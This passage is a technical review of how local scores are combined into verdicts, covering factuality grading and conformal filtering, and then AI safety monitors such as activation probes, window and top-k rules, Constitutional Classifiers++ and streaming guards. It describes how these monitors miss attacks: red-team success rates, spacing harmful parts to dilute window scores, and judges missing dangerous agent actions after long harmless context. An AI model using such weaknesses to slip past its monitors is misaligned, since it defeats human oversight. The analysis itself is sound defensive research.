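Some benchmarks use worst-case aggregation. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer based on it. If the prompt and document fail to support even one claim that needs support, the whole response counts as inaccurate. A model could pass this test by saying almost nothing, so a separate check fails responses that don't properly address the request. Three language models judge each response, and the benchmark averages their scores.

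*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Grounding v2, an updated version with better judges, as one of four tests in a larger suite. In the December 2025 results, scores ranged from 29.3 percent for o4-mini to 74.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test still separated the models of that time.

The suite's test on images is also all-or-nothing. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the reference facts, the image or common knowledge. One response about a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts, including the two yellow letters that spell "hi". It failed because it described the artist's signature as white and inside the mural, when the signature is black and below the mural.

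The main drawback of this kind of grading arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If each claim is correct with probability p and errors are independent, a response with n claims is entirely correct with probability pⁿ.

| Claims in the response | 98% accuracy per claim | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13% | 82% |
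| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 61% |

A model with 99 percent accuracy per claim gets everything right in 61 percent of responses with 50 claims, but in only 13 percent of those with 200. At 500 claims, it fails almost every time, and so does a model that makes twice as many errors, so the verdict barely separates the two. The verdict also doesn't separate a response with one error from a response with twenty. To pass 90 percent of the time at 200 claims, a model would need an accuracy of about 99.95 percent per claim.

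However, longer responses can also make models easier to tell apart. The models with 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy are only nine points apart at 10 claims, but almost 70 points apart at 200. All-or-nothing grading works best when a typical response has around one error, and it becomes uninformative when nearly all responses have several. The table is also somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent. A model that knows little about a subject tends to make several mistakes in the same answer, which leaves more of its other answers free of errors.

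Defenders of the rule can reply that a gate does not need to rank. Someone who has to approve a drug leaflet needs to know whether it contains an error. If 87 percent of drafts contain one, a gate that stops 87 percent is working correctly. Developers who also want to compare models can report the average alongside the worst-case score.

This is a good reply if something useful happens to the drafts that fail. If a model writes independent drafts of 200 claims, and each claim has a 99 percent chance of being correct, it would need between seven and eight drafts on average to produce one without errors. The checker also has to recognise that draft, which may be harder. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three judges on 402 human-labelled responses. With the best prompt for each, the judges passed between 32 and 56 percent of the faulty responses and failed between 5 and 17 percent of the sound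 ones.

The strictest judge was GPT-4o. If only 13 percent of drafts were sound and its error rates stayed the same, about 70 percent of the drafts it passed would contain an error. Newer judges are probably better, but a judge that screens long texts needs a very low miss rate, because most of the texts it checks are faulty.

### Cutting a text until it passes

A system can remove the doubtful claims from a faulty draft instead of rejecting the whole draft. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this while allowing for the scorer's mistakes. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method deletes claims so that everything left is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

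1. **Score the claims.** GPT-4 answers a prompt and splits the answer into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same prompt, and a claim scores higher if more of them support it.
2. **Find a safe threshold for each labelled answer.** People check every claim in n sample answers. For each answer, the safe threshold is the lowest one at which all the remaining claims are correct, which puts it just above the highest-scoring false claim.
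3. **Calibrate.** The method sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. **Filter.** In a new answer, it drops every claim that scores below this calibrated threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into prose.

With 49 labelled answers and α = 0.2, the calibrated threshold is the 40th lowest of their 49 safe thresholds. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the unknown safe threshold of its answer is equally likely to take any of the 50 possible ranks relative to those 49. It therefore has a 40/50, or 80 percent, chance of being among the lowest 40, in which case the calibrated threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer.

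This is a worst-case method, because one confidently stated falsehood determines the safe threshold for its whole answer. Unlike the product, it doesn't require calibrated probabilities or independent errors within an answer. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete almost everything.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled prompts and the new ones must be like random draws from the same pool. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims, which GPT-4 had written, and applying it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct outputs could then fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems.

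In another test, some of the true claims in the answers were replaced with plausible false ones, and correctness dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored correctness to the target, but left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know roughly how many such claims to expect.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for eight topics, aiming for 80 percent of filtered answers to be fully correct. For Mistral 7B, a small model, the result was 86 percent for inventions but only 73 percent for landmarks. Their own method adjusts the threshold to each prompt and brought every topic to between 79 and 82 percent.

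The amount of text kept depends heavily on the scorer. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, removing about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25 to 80 percent. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points, and on maths problems, removing a tenth raised it by as much.

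Rubashevskii and colleagues lost a much larger share of claims with Mistral 7B. At the same 80 percent target, the original method removed 81 to 90 percent of the claims, depending on the topic. It removed 82 percent of the correct ones and left fewer than four claims per answer. Their adaptive version removed about as many. A weaker model and less informative scores probably explain part of the difference from the GPT-4 results. Better scoring can therefore preserve more text than a better way of setting the threshold.

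A filter can also reach its target by deleting everything, because an empty answer counts as correct. Chen and colleagues therefore report how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. They found that at high targets, many outputs kept too little to be useful. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies the same trade-off in systems that search for documents in several rounds.

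Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be correct, such as 70 percent for biographies. This combines an average within each answer with a guarantee across answers. It kept more text, but they judged the gains to be small.

Reasoning is harder to filter than biography. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging claims separately works for biographies but not for arguments, where a statement needs support from what comes before it. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 got one of three powers of the imaginary unit i wrong while adding them. The filter removed the wrong step and left a correct but unfinished sum. A later method called *coherent factuality* addresses this by requiring the remaining steps to include the ones they rest on, but information about which steps depend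 on which is often unavailable.

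## The case for top-k and sliding-window rules

The case for a rule between the mean and the maximum depends on how harm and scoring errors are distributed in a text. Instructions for making a weapon take many words, so a good scorer should give high scores to many tokens in a row. A scorer's mistakes often come from single words, such as the name of a virus in a crossword clue. If both are true, the rule should flag an output only when several tokens score high, preferably close together.

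*PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reuses the hidden states of the model it checks. The paper states the first half of this claim as an observation, that safety risks typically appear across phrases or passages rather than in isolated tokens. Its monitor can therefore save computation by reporting a score only once every few tokens.

A simple model shows why the length of the window matters. Suppose a harmful passage raises the score of each of its L tokens by Δ, and every token's score also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over a window of m tokens reduces the noise to σ/√m. If the window fits inside the passage, its average still rises by the full Δ. If the window is longer than the passage, harmless tokens dilute the rise to ΔL/m. The ratio of signal to noise is then

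Δ√m / σ for m ≤ L, and ΔL / (σ√m) for m > L

The ratio is highest when the window is as long as the passage. For a 16-token passage with Δ = σ, the ratio is 1 for a single token, 2 for a 4-token window, 4 for a 16-token window and 2 for a 64-token window. At 256 tokens it is 1 again, the same as for a single token. Real gains are probably smaller, because a language model's activations at each token carry information about the tokens before it, so neighbouring errors tend to be correlated.

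### Rolling means and moving averages

The maximum of rolling means applies this idea directly. McKenzie and colleagues believed they were the first to use it in an activation probe, where it did worse than the mean.

An *exponential moving average* gives a similar result without a fixed window. It updates a running score e after each new local score s:

eₜ = w · sₜ + (1 − w) · eₜ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0

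The verdict is the highest value that e reaches. With a weight w of 0.5, a single score of 1 among zeros raises the average to 0.5, while a run of three raises it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag the run but not the single score. A gap does not completely reset the average, so the scores 1, 0, 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625.

A run of r scores of 1 gives 1 − (1 − w)ʳ, so with a smaller weight w, it takes a longer run to reach the same value. With w = 0.1, a single score of 1 gives only 0.1, and it takes seven in a row to pass 0.5.

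With a weight of 0.5, the moving average discounts earlier scores so quickly that it still behaves much like a maximum. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe with the mean, then tested it on cyberattack requests with both the mean and the moving average. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut the share of multi-turn attacks the probe missed from 63 to 5 percent, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8 to 75 percent. The overall weighted error rose from 6.2 to 8.6 percent, partly because of false alarms on inputs of about a million tokens, which a later section covers.

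Their preferred probe takes a weighted average within each 10-token window, using learned weights, and keeps the highest. They also tested a version that takes a hard maximum over single tokens instead. The windowed probe raised roughly half as many false alarms on short, legitimate security questions as the single-token version (6.7 versus 12.8 percent), but it missed more attacks that a language model had disguised as stories (42 versus 23 percent). The overall errors were statistically indistinguishable, at 2.6 percent with windows and 2.5 percent without.

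### What softmax weighting does with repeated evidence

The softmax-weighted rule also gives weight to repeated evidence, but ignores where it occurs. Its temperature setting determines how many moderately alarming units it takes to outweigh one very alarming unit.

In the earlier example, the single false spike in text A outranked the four adjacent harmful sentences in text B at α = 10 but not at α = 5. The order reverses at about α = 7.5. If both texts had 2,000 sentences instead of 200, with the rest harmless, the order would reverse at about α = 9.7. A developer who tunes α on short texts can therefore get a different ranking on long ones.

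Papers on probes often divide the scores by a temperature τ instead of multiplying them by α. Since τ = 1/α, a low τ gives an aggregate score close to the maximum, and a high τ gives one close to the mean.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic combined smoothing and softmax weighting in a system built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that uses activations from every layer of the model to give each token a *logit*, an unbounded score where 0 corresponds to a 50 percent probability of harm.

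During training, the probe averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The logit of 8 alone would correspond to a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the window average is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4 percent. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

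The second component is a way of training the probe on labels that each cover a whole exchange (a prompt and its answer). The probe has to give a score while the model is still writing, but the label does not mark where the harm begins. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, the same opening gets both labels in training. An ordinary loss, averaged over all tokens, would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the opening.

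Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label (1 for harmful), σ converts a logit into a probability, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. They set τ to 1.

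For example, a harmful exchange might have 180 opening positions with a logit of −4 and 20 harmful positions with a logit of 4. The opening makes up 90 percent of the positions but gets 0.3 percent of the weight. The loss is about 0.03, compared with 3.6 if every position counted equally, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless while adding little to the loss.

The opposite happens in a harmless exchange where one position scores 4 and the other 199 score −4. That one position gets 94 percent of the weight, and the loss is about 3.8, compared with 0.04 under a plain average. Training therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system where one flag stops the rest of the answer.

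This method weights the training losses, and its probe produces a new verdict after every token. The softmax-weighted rule of McKenzie and colleagues instead weights scores to produce one verdict for a finished text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both components on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. A probe with neither component let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, with about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeding. That was close to the result for a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The combination also outperformed two losses based on a running maximum, which can be hard to train.

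Windows of around 16 tokens did best, and performance fell with less smoothing or much more, as expected from the signal-to-noise argument. This is good evidence for smoothing when harmful answers are detailed instructions, but it doesn't show that 16 tokens would work for a short threat or a leaked password.

The full system runs a probe of this kind on every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model that reads the prompt and response together (see the next section). The final score gives 55 percent of the weight to the probe and 45 percent to the language model. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic and flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. It added about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier system that checked everything with a language model.

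Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier two-stage system without the probe refused slightly less production traffic (0.036 percent) but had more weaknesses per attempt. These figures describe the whole system, so comparing probes with and without each component gives better evidence for smoothing itself.

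### Averaging the eight most suspicious windows

Softmax weighting can still concentrate on one window. Xuanli He and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, therefore kept the 16-token windows but trained their probe on the average of the eight highest window scores:

z = (z̄₍₁₎ + z̄₍₂₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎) / 8

They describe this as requiring several windows to support a verdict, but the formula lets the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single spike falls inside 16 windows, so it can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. The rule is therefore less strict than requiring eight separate pieces of evidence, and most of its protection against a single odd token comes from averaging within each window.

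The second change is a penalty on uneven scores. It computes the variance of the window scores, giving more weight to suspicious windows:

V = Σ pₜ (z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), and μ is the average of the window scores under the same weights. Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss only for harmless examples, where isolated peaks are usually mistakes. Harmful conversations can have real evidence in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up. Applying the penalty to harmful examples too lowered performance.

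They compared the rules on biological-weapons conversations using a *log-space AUROC*, which covers false alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 percent and gives extra weight to the low end. The scores are percentages:

| Training rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Top eight windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top eight windows and variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

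Most of the gain comes from the top-eight rule. With Llama, ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40 to 98.21 percent, but the paper reports a 35.55 percent gain in detection at a 1 percent false alarm rate. That gain is probably in percentage points, because the paper also reports a log-space gain of "16.80%", which is the percentage-point difference between 65.35 and 82.15.

The gain was much smaller on the general high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, where the new probe beat the one with the softmax-weighted loss by 0.3 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. On Llama, the new probe averaged 66.5 over the six test sets, compared with 67.1 for a plain mean and 69.7 for attention weighting.

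He and colleagues note that these conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons data, which leaves less room for sustained evidence. They also blame a vaguer definition of what counts as harmful. Both conditions changed at once, so the test can't separate the effect of length.

### Waiting for a second flagged token

Some monitors require consecutive flags instead of averaging scores. Alibaba's Qwen team built a guard model that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the system flags a response only if two consecutive tokens are classified as unsafe or controversial. The team calls this *debouncing*, a term from electronics for ignoring the brief flicker of a switch.

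In almost 86 percent of test responses, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first problematic one. On average, the guard scored about two points below a version that reads the full response, but it can stop an answer before the user has seen all of it.

Requiring a second flag also delays detection. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares the Qwen guard, which has this requirement, with a new detector that flags the first score above a threshold. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the two detected similar shares of unsafe responses, but the Qwen guard had a median delay of 17 tokens and the new detector 8.3. At 5 percent, the delays were 7 and 5 tokens. The paper suggests that the decision rules may explain part of the difference. Requiring a second flag adds only one token of delay if the scores stay high, so most of the nine-token gap must come from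 the scorers, unless the Qwen guard's scores hover around the threshold.

A more serious objection is that a harmful answer can end before the rule responds. A one-word answer can confirm a dangerous guess, and an averaging window may treat it as noise. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) required the English guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* to be able to flag harmful answers of one to three tokens. It stops a response if one token has a risk of at least 0.975, which catches short, obvious harm, or if two consecutive tokens both reach 0.70, which catches weaker but repeated evidence.

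They warn that rules with long runs or windows do well on benchmarks where most unsafe answers are long and very short ones are too rare to affect the total score. Their own multilingual guard needs three consecutive tokens scoring 0.675 or above, so it cannot flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

The two-part rule is a sensible compromise if very high scores are reliable. But if the scorer sometimes gives a harmless word a score of 0.98, the first condition brings back the false alarms that the second was meant to prevent.

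### When top-k and window rules disagree

Top-k and window rules both discount a single spike, but only window rules depend on whether the remaining evidence is close together. The three 200-sentence texts from earlier show the difference. The false spike scores 0.90, each harmful sentence 0.80 and every other sentence 0.05.

| Rule | A: one false spike | B: four adjacent | C: four scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
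| Top-4 mean | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best window of four | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Moving average, w = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Moving average, w = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.13–0.23 |
| Two in a row at 0.70 or above | no flag | flag | no flag |

Every rule in the table separates B from A. Only the top-4 mean reliably ranks C above A, but it would flag a harmless text with scattered false spikes just as readily. For example, a chemistry lecture with four widely separated false spikes of 0.90 would score 0.90 under the top-4 mean and 0.26 under the window. Top-k is better if harm tends to be scattered and false spikes are rare, while a window is better if harm tends to be concentrated in one part of the text and false spikes are common.

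The moving average with w = 0.1 falls in between because it retains more of the earlier scores. It ranks C above A if the four harmful sentences in C are evenly spaced and no more than 20 sentences apart. At greater distances, each harmful sentence's effect on the average has mostly decayed before the next one occurs.

The result also depends on whether the window is measured in sentences or tokens. A window of four sentences misses C, but a window of 16 tokens covers only about a dozen English words. If all the tokens of one harmful sentence scored high, that sentence could fill the window, and C would be easy to catch. A window misses evidence when each piece is shorter than the window, as in a list of ingredients with one dangerous item per paragraph.

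An attacker who knows the rule could deliberately space out the harmful parts. He et al. acknowledge that harmless filler might dilute their window scores, but they did not test attackers who try this. They did test text disguised with simple ciphers. Once a model had learned to read a cipher, the existing probe, which uses the model's activations, detected harmful requests in that cipher with an AUROC of 97 to 99 percent. This result gives little evidence of how well the probe would detect harmful content spread over many paragraphs.

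### Choosing the window, and errors that last

*SpecGuard* (2026) shows how much the right window length depends on the attack. Its detector looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and its windows are measured in whole queries instead of tokens. Windows of 100 or 200 queries could completely miss an attack confined to one query, but a window of one caught it. Detecting rare but persistent attacks required large windows. The paper therefore recommends using a small set of window sizes instead of one. Using several sizes gives noise more chances to trigger a flag, so each size needs a somewhat higher threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

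No choice of window helps if the scorer's errors persist across many sentences. On 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous agents, such as crossword clues and translation requests, the top-eight probe's AUROC was 1.5 points higher than its predecessor's with Llama and 2.7 points higher with Qwen, but all the probes did worse than on the main tests. Most of them, including the top-eight probe, also flagged harmless conversations about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Suspicious words recur throughout such conversations, so the false evidence looks as sustained as real evidence.

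Lenin and colleagues found a similar problem in the first version of their guard. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged both answers in 46 percent of pairs and only the harmful one in 14 percent. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. It was reacting to the prompt, so its mistakes were not isolated spikes that a longer window could smooth away. They corrected much of this by training the guard on similar pairs, which changed the scorer and not just the aggregation rule.

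## The case for learned weights and whole-text judges

A fixed rule combines local scores the same way whatever the text is about. Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on nine sets of attacks and harmless requests, and the best one differed from set to set. If no fixed rule suits every task, developers can learn from data how much each part of a text should count. They can also have a language model read the whole text and judge it directly.

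### Faults that lie between the parts

Some faults involve more than one unit. If a report gives a warehouse's capacity as 400 tonnes on one page and 600 on another, either figure could be right, so a checker that reads each sentence alone can't detect the contradiction. Context can also keep a false sentence from misleading readers. An answer might state that a drug is safe in pregnancy, then add that this was the official advice until doctors discovered a risk.

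In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading texts entirely from true statements. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled them and had a language model retell them in the new order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a breakup, and the woman later goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her outing seems to provoke the violence.

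Every statement is still true, so an accurate fact checker gives both versions the same scores, and every aggregation rule produces the same result for both. FActScore, run with GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 50.5 percent, no better than guessing. The same model reached 64.2 percent when it compared the whole text with the source, which was the best result of any existing method in the test but still poor. Newer models would probably be better at judging whole texts, but checking single facts more accurately would not help FActScore here.

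Zheng and colleagues also tried a fix that keeps the local scores but adds a check on the order of events. It beat the other piece-by-piece methods by more than 8 percent. A relation between parts can therefore be scored as a separate unit, if the designer knows which relation to check.

A fact and the passage that contradicts it can be far apart. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured this distance in long stories written by AI. It averaged 31 percent of the story's length for contradictions about geography but only 5 percent for confusions of narrative perspective, so a fairly short window might catch confusions of perspective.

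A probe's scores depend more on context than a fact checker's, because a language model's activations at each token also reflect the tokens before it. But the activations cannot reflect later tokens, so a probe's score for a false claim stays the same even if the next sentence retracts the claim.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of AI research agents. Reading the whole text worked better for failures such as drifting off topic, but not for local failures such as missing evidence, which were better judged piece by piece. The surrounding text could make these local failures less noticeable when the judge read everything.

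### How attention pooling works

*Attention pooling* replaces fixed weights with learned ones. Let hᵢ be the list of activations at token i. The probe learns two vectors of the same length, a query q and a value v, and computes

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

verdict = Σ aᵢ (v·hᵢ)

Here q·hᵢ means multiplying the matching entries of q and hᵢ and adding the results. The value vector gives each token a local score, v·hᵢ, and the query vector determines how much that score counts. A probe with several *heads* learns one such pair of vectors per head and adds up their results.

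If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the verdict is the mean of the local scores. If q = αv, the formula becomes the softmax-weighted rule, which approaches the maximum as α grows. A version by the research group EleutherAI adds a learned term that depends on a token's position, and when that term is very large, only the last token counts.

If q and v point in different directions, the probe can also give a low-scoring token a lot of weight. For example, the title of a video game about spreading disease could count heavily as evidence that a conversation is harmless. A maximum would ignore that token, and a mean would weight it the same as any other.

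### Tests of learned weights

EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean and last-token probes on two collections of classification tasks, using activations from two small Gemma models. On the first collection, which includes news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but results with one head were mixed.

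On the second collection, Neurons in a Haystack, the last token generally beat the mean. Even an attention probe with one head beat the mean, but one with eight heads was not clearly better than the last token. This is surprising because an attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on that token. Training evidently does not always find the best rule the formula allows.

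EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly match the better of the two simpler probes on each dataset. That is still useful to a developer who does not know in advance which simpler probe will do better.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports larger gains from combining activations across a model's layers as well as its tokens. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot prompts labelled for toxicity, fixed pooling had an F1 score of 73.5 percent. Learning one weight per token and layer raised it to 80.5 percent, and a larger attention network raised it to 84.5 percent. Training the probes on a different dataset lowered the three ToxicChat scores to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9 percent, but the learned methods still scored higher than fixed pooling. The gain from simple weights depended on the model, and with GPT-OSS-20B it was less than two points.

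An automated search can also produce the aggregation rule itself. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, and started it from an attention probe. One of the resulting designs had a weighted error of 2.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for a plain attention probe. Its error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the windowed probe the researchers had designed themselves.

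### Asking the model a question at the end

A language model combines information from across a text, and a probe can use this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested a *suffix probe*, which appends a question to the user's prompt asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at one position at the end of the question. The model needs the relevant information at that position to predict an answer. An ordinary last-token probe reads whatever token comes last, which may be a full stop.

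On this task, the suffix probe, which asks the model a question, performed about as well as a local rule that takes a moving average of token scores. Both performed better than one separate classifier and worse than another, and those classifiers used about 2 and 9 percent as much compute as the guarded model. The suffix probe used about 3 percent, because the model has to process the question, while the moving average used about 0.1 percent. The researchers give these compute figures as illustrative.

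A *whole-text judge* uses the model's answer to such a question as the verdict. Developers can prompt an ordinary model or train one for the purpose. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the guarded model to complete the question with "harmful" or "not". The retrained layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much computation as the guarded model, and it added only about one layer's worth.

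### Judging a prompt and its answer together

Some answers are dangerous only as replies to a particular prompt, and some prompts seem harmless until the answer reveals their purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared an older system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers then tried to get past each system.

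| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system's similar rate makes chance a less likely explanation, although its testers had different questions and payment terms.

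The exchange classifier also cost about 50 percent more to run because it judged answers with a larger model than the older system did. Some of the gain may come from the larger model. The exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.073 percent for the older system, so the gain did not come from refusing more requests.

Judges may need to see more than the prompt and the answer. For example, a judge that can't see the retrieved documents an answer draws on can't tell whether the answer misreports them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that general-purpose judges see the prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, and that nobody had measured which inputs they need.

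### Learned weights on longer texts

With learned weights, as with the softmax-weighted rule, a single token can lose influence as the text grows. Suppose one token in a 200-token text has q·h = 6 and a score of 3, and every other token has q·h = 0 and a score of −1. That token gets 67 percent of the weight, and the verdict is 1.7. In a text of 2,000 tokens, it gets only 17 percent, and the verdict is −0.3. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag the short text and pass the long one.

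Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a limit similar to the one that McFee and colleagues found for the softmax-weighted rule. If the values of q·h lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n. The limit also applies to attention inside language models, and so to whole-text judges. In Gemma 7B, the average range was 5.8 on a text of about 4,000 tokens, which limits a token's weight to about 8 percent. With the same range, the limit at 100,000 tokens would be 0.3 percent. But some of the model's attention heads had ranges of up to 32.7, for which the limit has no practical effect at these lengths, so the proof doesn't show that judges must fail on texts of realistic length.

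Making the weights sharper as the text grows helps only partly. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a temperature tuned on tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, while one that fell as the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size tested, up to 364. In a different task, networks that had learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16 were right only 36.3 percent of the time when they put all their weight on one item in sets of 4,096. Small scoring errors that had not mattered in training were larger than the differences between the leading items.

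Kramár and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice when an attention probe trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long ones (details in the next section).

### What whole-text judges overlook

A model that can accept a long document may still miss a single error in it. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents and asked models to find them. F1 fell from 40 to 17 percent as documents grew from 2,500 to about 50,000 words. The test was strict because a model had to identify both the sentence and the type of error. The models were also fairly old, and GPT-4o was the best of them.

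Newer models have the same problem at greater lengths. According to *Classifier Context Rot*, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

The decline is abrupt for some models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A developer therefore has to test each judge on outputs as long as those it will score.

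Omissions are difficult for both approaches. If a clinical note leaves out an allergy, no unit of the note contains the fault, so no local score can flag it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges reading the whole note tend to overlook omissions too. Its remedy is to list the facts the note should contain and check for each one. This method also checks local units, but takes them from the source instead of the note.

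In that paper, the same judge scored 0.939 on errors of commission that the researchers constructed, but 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated. Tests with planted errors, including the financial one, may therefore make judges look better than they are.

When the aim is to estimate how often a system fails, developers can correct for a judge's known error rates, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends for judges of AI agents that carry out transactions. The correction is

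true fault rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge catches 20 percent of faults, has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and flags 5 percent of conversations, the true fault rate is about 21 percent. This correction does not show which unflagged conversations are faulty, so it cannot help a monitor that has to stop them.

### Verdicts without evidence

When a judge gives only a yes or no, the reviewer has to search the whole document for the fault, whereas a local score shows where to look. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that even a perfectly accurate yes-or-no classifier is "not helpful to the user", who cannot verify what it found.

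In this method, the judge flags sentences as inconsistent, the software deletes them, and the process repeats on the remaining text until the judge flags nothing more. A final call removes weak candidates from the flagged sentences. On documents of about 38 sentences, this was arguably the best method for locating the inconsistent sentences, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained any. Asking for evidence therefore makes a verdict easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

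### Cheap scores first, expensive reading second

Two-stage systems reduce the cost of whole-text judges by using a cheap score to select what the judge reads. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

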